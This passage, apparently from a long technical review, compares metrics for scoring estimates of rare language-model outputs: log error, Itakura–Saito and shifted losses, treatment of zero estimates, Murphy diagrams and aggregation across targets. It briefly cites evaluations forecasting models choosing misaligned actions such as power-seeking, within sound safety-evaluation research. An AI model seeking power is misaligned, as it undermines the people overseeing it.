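Jones and colleagues report both kinds of measure. They study how the risk from a language model grows with the number of queries it receives. Each query has some probability of producing a harmful output, and they use between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later queries. Their Gumbel-tail method fits a straight line to the ten highest test results on a transformed scale and extends it. The baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the test results on the same scale.

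They measure accuracy by the mean of |log₁₀ r|. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the results were:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(One table labels the last row as plain absolute errors, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1, and the main text confirms that these are log errors.)

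The middle row shows how an underestimate can do more harm when someone uses it in a further calculation. According to Jones and colleagues, the log-normal method's moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities led to extreme underestimates of how many queries would exceed a given level.

One measure of direction is the percentage of forecasts that fall below the truth. For the highest probability, this was 34% for Gumbel-tail forecasts and 72% for log-normal ones. Similar percentages are reported for tests of whether a model chooses misaligned actions, such as seeking power, under the label "mean underestimates fraction". This is the percentage of forecasts that were too low by any amount, not the average size of the shortfall. A forecast 1% below the truth counts the same as one a thousand times too low.

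Jones and colleagues also say that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time, which defines bias by the median instead of the mean. By that standard, the earlier unbiased estimator, which returns 100p in 1% of runs and zero otherwise, is heavily biased.

Measuring how often forecasts are too low can reveal differences between methods that average error doesn't show. When Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions about misaligned actions into one score, the Gumbel-tail method had a larger mean absolute error than the log-normal method (0.07 against 0.06) but a smaller mean absolute log error (0.10 against 0.14). The methods look similar on these measures, but 80% of the log-normal forecasts were too low, compared with about 22% of the Gumbel-tail ones.

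A signed average reflects both the size and the direction of the errors. Let A be the mean of |log₁₀ r| over the targets and B the mean of log₁₀ r. Overestimates contribute (A + B)/2 to A, and underestimates contribute (A − B)/2. For example, if A is 1.5 and B is 0.9, overestimates contribute 1.2 orders of magnitude and underestimates 0.3. Reporting B alone would be misleading, since large errors in opposite directions can cancel.

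*Predicting Memory Compiler Performance Outputs using Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2020) uses symmetric percentage bias, (e^|ln r| − 1) × 100, which gives 900% for a tenfold error in either direction. A signed version also shows the direction, but the paper omits the sign because only the size of the error matters for its purposes.

An average can hide a few disastrous underestimates, so it helps to also report the share of targets whose errors exceed some limit. Parulekar and Liu used this share to test how GA-AMLS depends on the distribution it fits to activations. On 12 hexadecimal targets in the 2-layer model, their default setting gave one estimate at least a thousand times too low. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. A change in average loss would have shown less directly that the method was failing on almost every target.

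### Comparing methods without choosing a loss

Another way to avoid choosing α is to check whether one method is better under every proper loss. Each proper loss is a weighted sum of decision losses over thresholds, so it is enough to compare the methods' average decision loss at each threshold. Ehm and colleagues plot this average against the threshold, with one curve for each method, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one method's curve is never above another's, that method does at least as well under every proper loss. If the curves cross, each method is better for some decisions.

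Comparing the two curves takes a finite number of checks. The difference between them is a straight line between neighboring estimates, so the curves only need to be checked at each estimate and just below it. For 256 targets and two methods, that is at most 1,024 checks.

In practice, often neither of two methods is better at every threshold. In an artificial data set in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found a clear winner in only three of the 45 pairs. They also compared forecasts of US inflation over 129 quarters from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, but the differences were within the margin of error at every threshold. For the probability of a recession in the current quarter, professional forecasters beat a statistical model at all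 thresholds. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends this kind of comparison to forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

A Murphy diagram of GA-AMLS and QLD would show at which thresholds each is more useful. The benchmark's targets all have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At a threshold below that range, every target warrants a safeguard, so only underestimates can lead to a wrong decision. At a threshold above it, no target warrants one, so only overestimates can. QLD tends to overestimate, which should help it at low thresholds and hurt it at high ones. GA-AMLS can't have the lower curve at every threshold, because QLD has a lower Itakura–Saito loss, and that loss is proper.

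A similar check works for any loss that depends only on r and increases as r moves away from 1. This includes log error and the scaled losses at every α, even α = 1.5, which the diagram does not cover because that loss is not proper. For each factor m above 1, the check compares two shares between methods: the share of targets overestimated by more than m and the share underestimated by more than m. If both shares are no higher for one method than for the other at every m, its average loss is also no higher under any such loss, because the average is a weighted sum of these shares over all values of m.

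These two curves also show accuracy and caution separately. A reader worried about missed failures can check how often a method's estimates are more than 100 times too low, and one worried about false alarms can check the other curve.

Ehm and colleagues agree that anyone who pays or ranks forecasters should announce a single loss beforehand. They recommend Murphy diagrams when the costs are unknown, when many people will use the forecasts for different purposes, or when the goal is to develop methods in general. An auditor with a specific decision to make should therefore choose the threshold or α before seeing any results. On the Wu and Hilton targets, moving α from 1.5 to 2 changes the winner in 20 of the 24 combinations, so anyone who chose α after seeing the results could largely choose the winner too.

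## Scoring an estimate of zero

A zero estimate is the most extreme underestimate possible, with r = 0. Its penalty can be mild or infinite, depending on the metric.

| Metric | Penalty for a zero estimate | Overestimate with the same penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p² | twofold |
| Absolute relative error | 1 (an error of −100%) | twofold |
| Squared relative error | 1 | twofold |
| Absolute or squared log error | infinite | none |
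| Itakura–Saito loss | infinite | none |

On relative error, an estimate of zero scores better than an estimate more than twice the true probability p. Log error and the Itakura–Saito loss instead penalize zeros too heavily. An estimator that returns zero for one target in 256 and exactly p for the rest has an infinite average loss, the same as a program that always returns zero.

For the Itakura–Saito loss, the infinity comes from decisions that nobody faces. Like every proper loss, it is a weighted sum of decision costs over thresholds. At a threshold t below p, a developer who trusts a zero skips a safeguard worth buying, which adds p − t times the cost of the failure. That is never more than p times the cost of the failure. But the loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/t², and the total over all thresholds down to zero is infinite. If the lowest threshold at which anyone would act is t₀,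 the total for a zero estimate is only

p/t₀ − ln(p/t₀) − 1,

which is 992 when p = 10⁻⁹ and t₀ = 10⁻¹². A finite penalty for zeros is therefore easy to justify, but its size depends on a choice of t₀ or something equivalent.

### A count of zero and a belief of zero

A zero from naive sampling means only that the event occurred in none of n draws, which is compatible with any p well below 1/n. Someone who reports zero as a belief, however, claims that the event can't happen and would pay nothing for a safeguard against it. An infinite penalty for that belief is fair if the event can happen.

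Losses such as Itakura–Saito treat every estimate as a belief about the target's probability p, so a count must be converted into a belief before it is scored. Suppose an experimenter knows that the targets' probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Before sampling, the mean of p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. After 65,536 draws without the event, Bayes' rule lowers the mean by only about a fifth, to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the zero count carries very little information. Reporting this new mean minimizes the expected value of a proper loss, and the mean is positive for anyone who isn't certain that the event is impossible.

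This conversion requires n and some prior idea of where p lies. A benchmark that records only p̂ has neither, so it has to handle the zero another way.

### Dropping zeros or setting a floor

The simplest remedy is to leave zeros out of the average, but this can favor an estimator that fails on many targets. Suppose one estimator is within a factor of two on 100 of 256 targets and returns zero on the rest, while another is within a factor of three on all 256. Without the zeros, the first looks better. Leaving them out also badly distorts the score for naive sampling, because at p = 10⁻⁹ the only runs left in the average are those that overestimate p by a factor of 15,000 or more.

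Comparing two methods only on targets where both give positive estimates is fairer, but those will mostly be the easier targets.

Another common remedy is to replace each zero with a small constant, c, but the result then depends on c. Suppose estimator A is off by a factor of two on 60% of targets and returns zero on the other 40%, whose probabilities have a geometric mean of 10⁻⁷. Estimator B is off by a factor of 100 on every target and never returns zero, so its average |log₁₀ r| is 2. A's average is 1.38 with c = 10⁻¹⁰, which is better than B's, but 2.18 with c = 10⁻¹², which is worse. Each further tenfold cut in c adds 0.4 to A's average, because 40% of its estimates are zeros.

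Economists have the same problem with outcomes such as earnings, which are zero for some people. Many measure the effect of a treatment on log(1 + Y), or a similar function of the outcome Y, and read the result as a percentage change. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if the treatment changes the share of people with a zero outcome, changing the units of Y, such as from dollars to cents, changes the estimated effect, and some choice of units can give it any size. Changing units is equivalent to changing the constant c in log(c + Y), and the estimated effect grows without limit as c approaches zero.

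If the nonzero values of Y are already large, multiplying Y by a factor k changes the estimated effect by about ln k times the treatment's effect on the share of nonzero outcomes. Chen and Roth reran the analyses of ten papers from the *American Economic Review* after multiplying the outcome by 100. In five of them, the estimated effect changed by more than 100%. In one of the five, the treatment had raised the share of nonzero outcomes by 5.5 percentage points, so the rule predicts a change of 0.253. The estimate rose by 0.252, from 0.201 to 0.453. The estimate changed by less than 10% in only three of the ten papers, and in all three the treatment changed the share of zeros by about one percentage point or less.

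*Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that regressions on log(1 + Y) can also produce estimates with the wrong sign in expectation. This resembles the reversal between estimators A and B.

Chen and Roth suggest, as one alternative, stating explicitly how much a change from zero to a positive value is worth. For an estimator, that could mean counting every zero as a thousandfold underestimate, which gives a log error of 3 and an Itakura–Saito loss of 992 at every p. A benchmark can do this because it has both p̂ and p for each target, whereas an economist sees each person either with the treatment or without it. The loss for positive estimates must also be capped at the penalty for a zero. Otherwise an estimate 10,000 times too low would have a larger loss than a zero, and a method could improve its score by rounding down to zero.

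A fixed penalty of this kind keeps the score scale-invariant but makes it improper. The Itakura–Saito loss is the only loss that is both proper and scale-invariant, and it is infinite at an estimate of zero, so any loss that is finite there lacks at least one of those properties.

### Why an upper bound works only for naive sampling

If an event never occurs in n independent draws, a statistician can report an upper bound on its probability p instead of an estimate of zero. The chance of seeing no occurrences is about e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np is 3. So 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on p.

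For n = 65,536 the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is above every target in the Wu and Hilton data. As an estimate it would be 4.6 times too high at p = 10⁻⁵ and 46,000 times too high at 10⁻⁹, with Itakura–Saito losses of 0.7 and 9.7. If the targets were spread evenly on a log scale and every run found no occurrences, these losses would average 5.2, compared with 2.4 for the best constant. But a bound is meant to exceed p almost always, and scoring it as an estimate penalizes it for that. A better test is how often p lies below the bound.

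When an importance sampler finds no events, 3/n bounds the event's probability under the altered distribution g that it samples from, not p. A bound on p requires multiplying 3/n by the largest weight, f(x)/g(x), among inputs that could produce the event. Suppose g halves the probability of certain tokens at each of 30 positions. An input made up of those tokens has a weight of 2³⁰, so with 2¹⁶ samples the bound becomes 2³⁰ × 3/2¹⁶, or about 49,000, which is uninformative because p can't exceed 1.

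An empty run is least informative when the sampler has moved away from the inputs that produce the rare event, which is also when empty runs are most likely. MHIS draws its samples from a random walk, so successive samples resemble each other, and even the upper limit of 3/n under the altered distribution is too low.

### Fitting a curve before scoring

Wu and Hilton avoid infinite losses by transforming every estimate before they score it. They replace p̂ with

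a·p̂ᶜ + b

and choose a, b and c to minimize the Itakura–Saito loss, separately for each method, model and input distribution. To score a target, they fit the three constants to the other targets and apply the curve to the one they left out. A target's own probability therefore has no influence on its transformed estimate. The loss that Hilton plots when presenting the results is the average over these left-out targets.

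The constant a corrects an error that is the same on every target. The power c stretches or compresses the estimates on a log scale, which helps if a method exaggerates the differences between targets. An estimate of zero becomes b on every target.

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best b is close to the mean probability of the targets on which the method returned zero. If those targets lie evenly on a log scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their mean is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and once b is fitted, the loss on each zero is at most about 2.1. A sampler that returns zero mainly on the rarest tokens can score well, because its zeros are a fairly reliable sign that a token is rare.

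A method that returns zero for every target gets the same score as the best constant estimate, so the Alignment Research Center uses that score for naive sampling.

Parulekar and Liu object that the fit uses the true probabilities of rare events, which nobody would have in practice. Every benchmark needs those probabilities to compute a loss, but here they also change the estimates. Leaving one target out doesn't fix this, because the other targets still give the range of the answer. The best constant also benefits from knowing this range. It scores about 2.4 on evenly spread targets without any information about the model, but a user with one new event wouldn't know that its probability lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

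The argument for the fit is that it measures how much information an estimate carries after calibration. An estimator that is always 1,000 times too high has a fitted loss of zero. That score is right for judging whether the estimator's output determines p, but wrong for a developer who plans to act on the raw number.

A developer could calibrate a method on events common enough to measure by sampling, then apply the same curve to rarer ones. This would test practical use more fairly, but the curve might fit the rarer events badly. QLD overestimates most on the rarest targets, so a correction based on common events might be too small for them. The value of b would come from the common events the method had missed, and would probably be far too high for an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

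### Shifting the loss

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss changes the penalty rather than the estimates. Parulekar and Liu replace the weight t^(−α) on threshold t with (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a small positive constant. The weight then levels off at thresholds below ε instead of growing without limit, so the loss stays finite when the estimate is zero.

Substituting s = t + ε in the integral shows that this is the same as adding ε to both p and p̂ before computing the loss. (The factor p^(α−2), which balances rare and common targets, still uses the original p.) At α = 2 the result is the Itakura–Saito loss between p + ε and p̂ + ε. For an estimate of zero it equals

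p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε).

The method thus has the same weakness as log(c + Y), because the loss treats a zero as an underestimate by a factor of 1 + p/ε, which depends on the choice of ε. The table gives the penalty for a zero at the two settings the paper uses most.

| True probability p | α = 1.5, ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | α = 2, ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 334 | 303,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,377 | 30 million |

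The penalty for an estimate of zero is roughly proportional to the target's probability p at α = 2 and to √p at α = 1.5, so the most probable targets that a method missed dominate its average. At α = 2, a zero on a target with probability 10⁻⁵ adds 10,000 times as much penalty as a zero on one with probability 10⁻⁹.

Some increase with p is reasonable. Estimating zero for an event with probability 10⁻⁵ is worse than doing so for one with probability 10⁻⁹, because it leads to wrong decisions over a wider range of thresholds. But this increase means that the loss isn't scale-invariant for zeros, although Parulekar and Liu list approximate scale invariance among its properties.

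Their theorem guarantees approximate scale invariance only for errors up to a chosen factor m. If p_min is the smallest true probability and

ε ≤ (p_min/m) × ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1),

the shift lowers the loss for any such error by at most a fraction η. With p_min = 10⁻⁹, m = 10, η = 5% and α = 1.5, the limit is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the value in the table. At α = 2 the paper also requires every underestimate to cost more than an overestimate by the same factor. Applied to errors between 1% and tenfold, this lowers the limit to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³.

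A zero corresponds to an infinite m, for which no positive ε satisfies the bound. The guarantee doesn't cover large positive errors at these settings either. For a thousandfold underestimate at p = 10⁻⁹, the shift lowers the loss by 56% at α = 1.5 and by 25% at α = 2. A smaller ε would reduce this distortion but increase the loss for zeros.

This softening also has a benefit. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ is no more useful than zero for any real decision, yet at p = 10⁻⁹ its ordinary Itakura–Saito loss is 100 billion. With the shift, its loss is almost exactly the same as that of an estimate of zero.

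### The importance samplers change places with QLD

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average with the fitted curve. But when Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with the shifted loss, QLD did far better than both.

| Model | ITGIS, α = 1.5 | MHIS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | ITGIS, α = 2 | MHIS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 |
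| 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 |

Across the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, an importance sampler beats QLD in two at α = 1.5 and in none at α = 2. Both wins are by ITGIS on the same input distribution. An estimator that always returned zero would score about 720 at α = 1.5 if the targets were spread evenly on a log scale. On the 4-layer model, the raw ITGIS estimates score hardly better than that.

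The ranking changed partly because the raw scores penalize the samplers heavily for zeros that the fitted curve had turned into sensible small numbers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which had wrongly rejected some valid solutions when searching for the shortest activation vector that produces the target token, so part of QLD's gain has nothing to do with zeros. The shape of the loss doesn't explain the change, since at α = 2 the shifted loss is nearly the same as the one Wu and Hilton used. A clean comparison would apply the fitted curve and the shifted loss to the same corrected estimates.

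Even so, the bug can't explain why the samplers themselves score so badly at α = 2. An overestimate on these targets can score at most about 20, so an average of 84,000 has to come from underestimates. Six zeros on targets near 10⁻⁵, out of 2,048 targets, would account for the ITGIS average on the 1-layer model, but it would take more than 50,000 zeros on targets at 10⁻⁹ to produce the same average. The average score is therefore a very poor measure of how often a method returns zero.

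A simple rule would also improve the samplers' scores. If they returned 10⁻⁹ whenever they found nothing, the penalty for each former zero on a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would fall from 30 million to about 10,000 at α = 2, and from 3,377 to 196 at α = 1.5. The rule would not improve the sampling itself, so a large gap in raw scores is weak evidence that QLD's estimates are more informative.

Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. At α = 1.5, the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD had the same result at every value. At α = 2, QLD stayed ahead on all three models whenever ε was at least 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. The ranking of those two methods is therefore fairly robust to the choice of ε. The importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking relative to the other methods changed at the largest values.

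QLD returned zero at least once, although Parulekar and Liu describe it as avoiding zeros. Its smallest possible positive estimate is 2⁻³², which is at most 43,000 times too low on these targets. The loss from an underestimate of that size is about 105 times as high at α = 2 as at α = 1.5, and the ratio is lower for smaller errors. On the hexadecimal inputs to the 2-layer model, QLD's average loss is 220 times as high at α = 2 as at α = 1.5, which is too large a ratio for positive estimates alone. Listing the number of zeros for each method, grouped by the size of p, would have shown this directly and given readers a figure that doesn't depend on ε.

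## Combining scores over many targets

A published score for a language model estimator is usually an average over hundreds of targets. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what an estimator with no information about individual targets would score, and whether a few targets account for most of the average.

### The best constant as a baseline

The best constant estimate is the arithmetic mean of p under the Itakura–Saito loss and the geometric mean under squared log error. If p is spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, ln p is uniform over an interval of width L = ln 10⁴ ≈ 9.21. The arithmetic mean is then (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁹)/L ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, and the geometric mean is 10⁻⁷.

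Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the average for a constant c is

E[p]/c + ln c − E[ln p] − 1.

At c = E[p] the first and last terms cancel, leaving the log of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, ln 10.86 ≈ 2.38. Under squared log error, the best constant's average loss is the variance of ln p, which is L²/12 ≈ 7.07.

On the real targets, Wu and Hilton found that the best constant scored 2.49 to 2.62 on the Itakura–Saito loss, depending on the model, and 6.47 to 6.98 on squared log error. The Itakura–Saito scores are higher than calculated and the squared log error scores are lower, mainly because the real targets skew towards lower probabilities. The 1-layer data has about 800 targets per factor of ten below 5 × 10⁻⁹ but only about 375 per factor of ten above 5 × 10⁻⁷. This skew lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean and slightly narrows the spread of ln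 p.

The baseline also varies between input distributions. Its Itakura–Saito loss is 1.91 for English words in the 1-layer model and 2.99 for inputs ending in a colon in the 2-layer model. A score of 2.1 would be worse than the baseline in the first case and clearly better in the second.

### Wu and Hilton's scores

The table gives the averages over the eight input distributions, after the fitted transformation described in the previous section.

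| Method | Itakura–Saito, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Squared log error, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 6.47 | 6.87 | 6.98 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 5.77 | 6.12 | 6.33 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 3.82 | 4.94 | 4.98 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 3.23 | 4.04 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.81 |

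Dividing each score by the baseline's makes the table easier to read. On the Itakura–Saito loss, Gaussian Logit Difference removes only 3% to 5% of the constant baseline's loss. From the 1-layer model to the 4-layer one, the reduction falls from 32% to 18% for QLD and from 45% to 27% for ITGIS, but rises from 38% to 44% for MHIS.

Some of the gaps are too small to support a ranking. On the 2-layer model, MHIS beats ITGIS by 0.04 on average, but the difference varies widely across the eight distributions, giving a standard error of about 0.26. Even on the 4-layer model, where MHIS leads by 0.44, the standard error is 0.28. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that ITGIS does better on small models and MHIS on large ones for other kinds of input.

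### Translating a score into a factor

MHIS scored 1.48 on the 4-layer model. An estimator would get the same score by overestimating every target by a factor of about 11, or underestimating every target by a factor of about 3.8. The errors of MHIS must have varied across targets, because the fitted transformation would have removed an error common to all of them.

The fit allows a more useful translation. Multiplying every fitted estimate by a constant k changes the average loss to

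E[1/r]/k + E[ln r] + ln k − 1,

which is lowest at k = E[1/r]. Since the fit has already chosen the best scale, E[1/r] must be 1, and the average loss is simply the average of ln r. A score of 1.48 therefore means that the fitted estimates are too high by a factor of e^1.48 ≈ 4.4 in the geometric mean. (This is exact for the targets used in the fit and approximate for the left-out targets that Wu and Hilton scored.) The fit leans high because the Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates so heavily.

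Squared log error is easier to interpret. The square root of its average over targets is the root-mean-square error in ln p̂, so the 4-layer MHIS score of 2.81 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of e^1.68 ≈ 5.3, and the constant's score of 6.98 to a factor of 14. If the log errors were normally distributed around zero, about 83% of the MHIS estimates would be within a factor of ten of the truth.

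The Itakura–Saito loss and squared log error rank the methods' averages in the same order for all three models, but their rankings often differ within a single setting. They order QLD and ITGIS differently in 7 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. For hexadecimal inputs to the 1-layer model, QLD has a lower Itakura–Saito loss than ITGIS (2.00 against 2.05) but a higher squared log error (4.49 against 3.72). The reversal is larger for English words, where QLD's Itakura–Saito loss is 1.24 against 1.45 for ITGIS, and its squared log error is 3.26 against 1.84.

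A likely cause is that ITGIS makes a few large underestimates. If log errors are normal, the fitted Itakura–Saito loss should be half the squared log error. For ITGIS on English words it is well over half (1.45 against 0.92), which is consistent with some estimates being far too low. For QLD it is less than half. This diagnosis is rough because each loss has its own fit, but it requires only the two published averages.

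### When a few targets set the mean

Without a fit, the estimates can produce much more extreme averages. In Parulekar and Liu's results, QLD at α = 2 averages 857 across the eight input distributions on the 4-layer model. The hexadecimal inputs score 6,750 and account for 98% of that average. The median score is about 5.

Even the average loss of 6,750 may come from very few tokens. The hexadecimal set for this model has 135 targets, so their total loss is about 911,000. A single zero estimate for a target with p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ would account for all of it. One token out of 1,927 could therefore have raised the method's overall average from about 13 to 857.

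The average also depends on whether distributions or targets get equal weight. The usual method averages within each distribution first. The hexadecimal distribution has 135 targets and the others have 256 each, so each hexadecimal target gets almost twice the weight of a target from another distribution. If every target counted equally, QLD's average would be 487 instead of 857.

This choice also affects the near tie between QLD and GA-AMLS on the 2-layer model at α = 1.5, which comes from the hexadecimal inputs. All figures below follow from Parulekar and Liu's published losses.

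| Summary of the 2-layer results, α = 1.5 | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over distributions | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Mean over targets | 53.0 | 39.8 |
| Median distribution | 52.6 | 21.0 |
| Mean of the middle four distributions | 53.6 | 21.2 |
| Worst distribution | 93.0 | 272.6 |
| Distributions with the lower loss | 2 | 6 |

QLD scores about the same under every kind of average, while GA-AMLS comes close to QLD's score only under the mean over distributions. An auditor could reasonably prefer GA-AMLS here if the model receives ordinary text, but not if its inputs resemble hexadecimal strings.

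The raw estimates score worse than a constant on every input distribution. At α = 1.5, the constant 10⁻⁷ averages 4.6 on evenly spread targets, while the four methods that Parulekar and Liu tested all score at least 6.2 for every model and input distribution. At α = 2, the methods' lowest score is 3.1, compared with 2.4 for the best constant. QLD beats the constant after a fit, so the poor raw scores are due more to poor calibration than to a lack of information.

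### Medians, quantiles, shares and wins

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have studied this problem because they usually average scores over many games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that a few games could dominate the mean. On one of 55 Atari games, two programs scored over 50 times the human level, which alone adds about 0.9 to each program's mean. The median has the opposite weakness, since a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

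An invented example shows how errors in probability estimates affect such summaries. Method A's estimates are too high by a factor of 2 on 90 of 100 targets and too low by a factor of 100,000 on the other ten. Method B's estimates are too high by a factor of 8 on every target.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute log₁₀ error | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Median absolute log₁₀ error | 0.30 | 0.90 |
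| 95th percentile of absolute log₁₀ error | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| Share within a factor of ten | 90% | 100% |
| Targets on which the method is closer | 90 | 10 |
| Mean Itakura–Saito loss | 10,000 | 1.2 |

**Medians** don't show how much worse the errors are on the worse half of the targets. They also affect which errors a developer has reason to fix. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, a 2026 analysis of leaderboards, points out that any improvement on any task can raise a mean, but only tasks that cross a threshold can raise a median. A developer judged on the median error would have no reason to fix method A's ten disastrous estimates.

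**Interquartile means** drop the best and worst quarters of the scores and average the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend them because they are less sensitive to outliers than the mean and need fewer repeated runs than the median. But dropping the worst quarter can hide failures. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration in reinforcement learning, one variant ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median because it collapsed on some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean discarded those runs.

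Trimming makes sense when extreme scores are mostly due to chance. For GA-AMLS and QLD, nearly all the error recurs from run to run, so a very bad estimate usually means the method consistently does badly on that target. Discarding the worst quarter would also hide estimates of zero, since a method could return zero for almost a quarter of its targets and still have a finite interquartile mean log error.

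**Quantiles** such as the 95th percentile reveal method A's failures, but they don't reflect the size of errors beyond the chosen point. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) cautions that they also need enough data. With 256 targets, the 95th percentile is about the 13th-largest error, and the 99th is about the third-largest.

**The share within a factor of ten** is easy to explain, but it counts an estimate 11 times too high the same as an estimate of zero. It also needs a baseline. If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, any constant estimate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ is within a factor of ten of half of them, so a share of 50% requires no skill.

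**Geometric means** suit some ratios, and *KernelGenBench* (2026) uses them to average the speedups from AI-written code. But the geometric mean of r would be a poor score for an estimator, because tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates cancel to give a perfect 1. Replacing r with 1/r whenever r is below 1 prevents this, and the geometric mean then equals 10 raised to the mean absolute log₁₀ error.

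**Win counts** ignore the size of each win. If method A is closer than method B on 90 of 100 targets, its count is 90 whether it is exactly right on those targets or only slightly better than B. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a related measure, the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task, to show how consistent an improvement is. They found that several published improvements scored only 50% to 70% on this measure.

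Win counts also depend on which other methods are compared. Across Wu and Hilton's 24 settings, MHIS has the lowest Itakura–Saito loss in 12, ITGIS in 11 and QLD in one. Without ITGIS, QLD's count would rise from one to six with no change in its estimates. In the reliability benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues, strategies built on the PC-Kriging surrogate took roughly half of the first places, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many strategies used each surrogate.

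A plot can preserve most of this information. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which show the share of results above each possible score. For rare probabilities, the two curves described earlier are profiles of this kind. They show the share of targets overestimated or underestimated by more than each factor m. Together, they show the median, the share within any factor and the size of the worst errors.

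### Results by rarity

Averages over all targets can also hide a change in accuracy as events become rarer. Parulekar and Liu group the targets by how often each event occurred in the reference samples, which is the same as grouping them by p. The table gives the average loss at α = 1.5 for each group, with the groups converted to probabilities. The last two columns are calculations for estimators that always return the same number, assuming an even spread within each group.

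| True probability p | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | Always 0 | Always 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 | 49 | 9.7 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 | 89 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 | 162 | 1.2 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 | 429 | 0.3 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 | 1,725 | 6.7 |

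On the 1-layer model, QLD's loss falls from 139 on the rarest targets to 14 on the most common. An estimator would get a loss of 139 by overestimating every target by a factor of about 5,000, and a loss of 14 by overestimating by a factor of about 80. GA-AMLS has a fairly steady loss on the 1-layer model, but on the 2-layer model its loss jumps to 89 in the most common band, which has 26% of the targets but contributes 59% of the method's total loss. The 4-layer results are similar. GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD in every band except the most common, where its loss is 31 and QLD's is 10.

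These figures support Parulekar and Liu's conclusion that the advantage of GA-AMLS lies mainly in the rarer events, but the loss exaggerates that advantage. The shift ε, which keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero, also limits the penalty for any underestimate. In the rarest band that limit is between about 33 and 69, depending on p, whereas the penalty for an overestimate can reach thousands. An estimator that always returned zero would score 49 in that band, better than QLD on all three models, but it would do far worse than either method in the most common band.

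Some dependence on rarity is also unavoidable. An estimator that can't tell two tokens apart has to give them the same estimate, which will be too high for the rarer one and too low for the more common one. Even the ideal estimator with limited information therefore tends to overestimate the rarest targets and underestimate the most common ones. Overestimating the rarest targets would not by itself indicate a flaw, but QLD overestimates them by far more than limited information requires, since a constant estimate of 10⁻⁷ scores 9.7 in the rarest band.

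### Giving rarer targets more weight

A single average can give rarer targets more weight, as an alternative to reporting bands separately. Parulekar and Liu do this by multiplying each target's loss by p^(α−2−γ), where γ is zero or more. The factor p^(α−2) is the scaling used so far. The additional factor p^(−γ) makes a target that is ten times rarer count 10^γ times as much for the same ratio r.

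They suggest γ between 0.5 and 1 for stress tests of the rarest events, and between 1 and 2 for audits of catastrophic risk. These settings concentrate the average's weight on a small part of the data. The table assumes 256 targets spread evenly on a log scale. Its last column applies the earlier effective sample size formula to the target weights.

| γ | Weight on targets between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ | Equivalent number of equally weighted targets |
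|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 256 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 109 |
| 1 | 90% | 56 |
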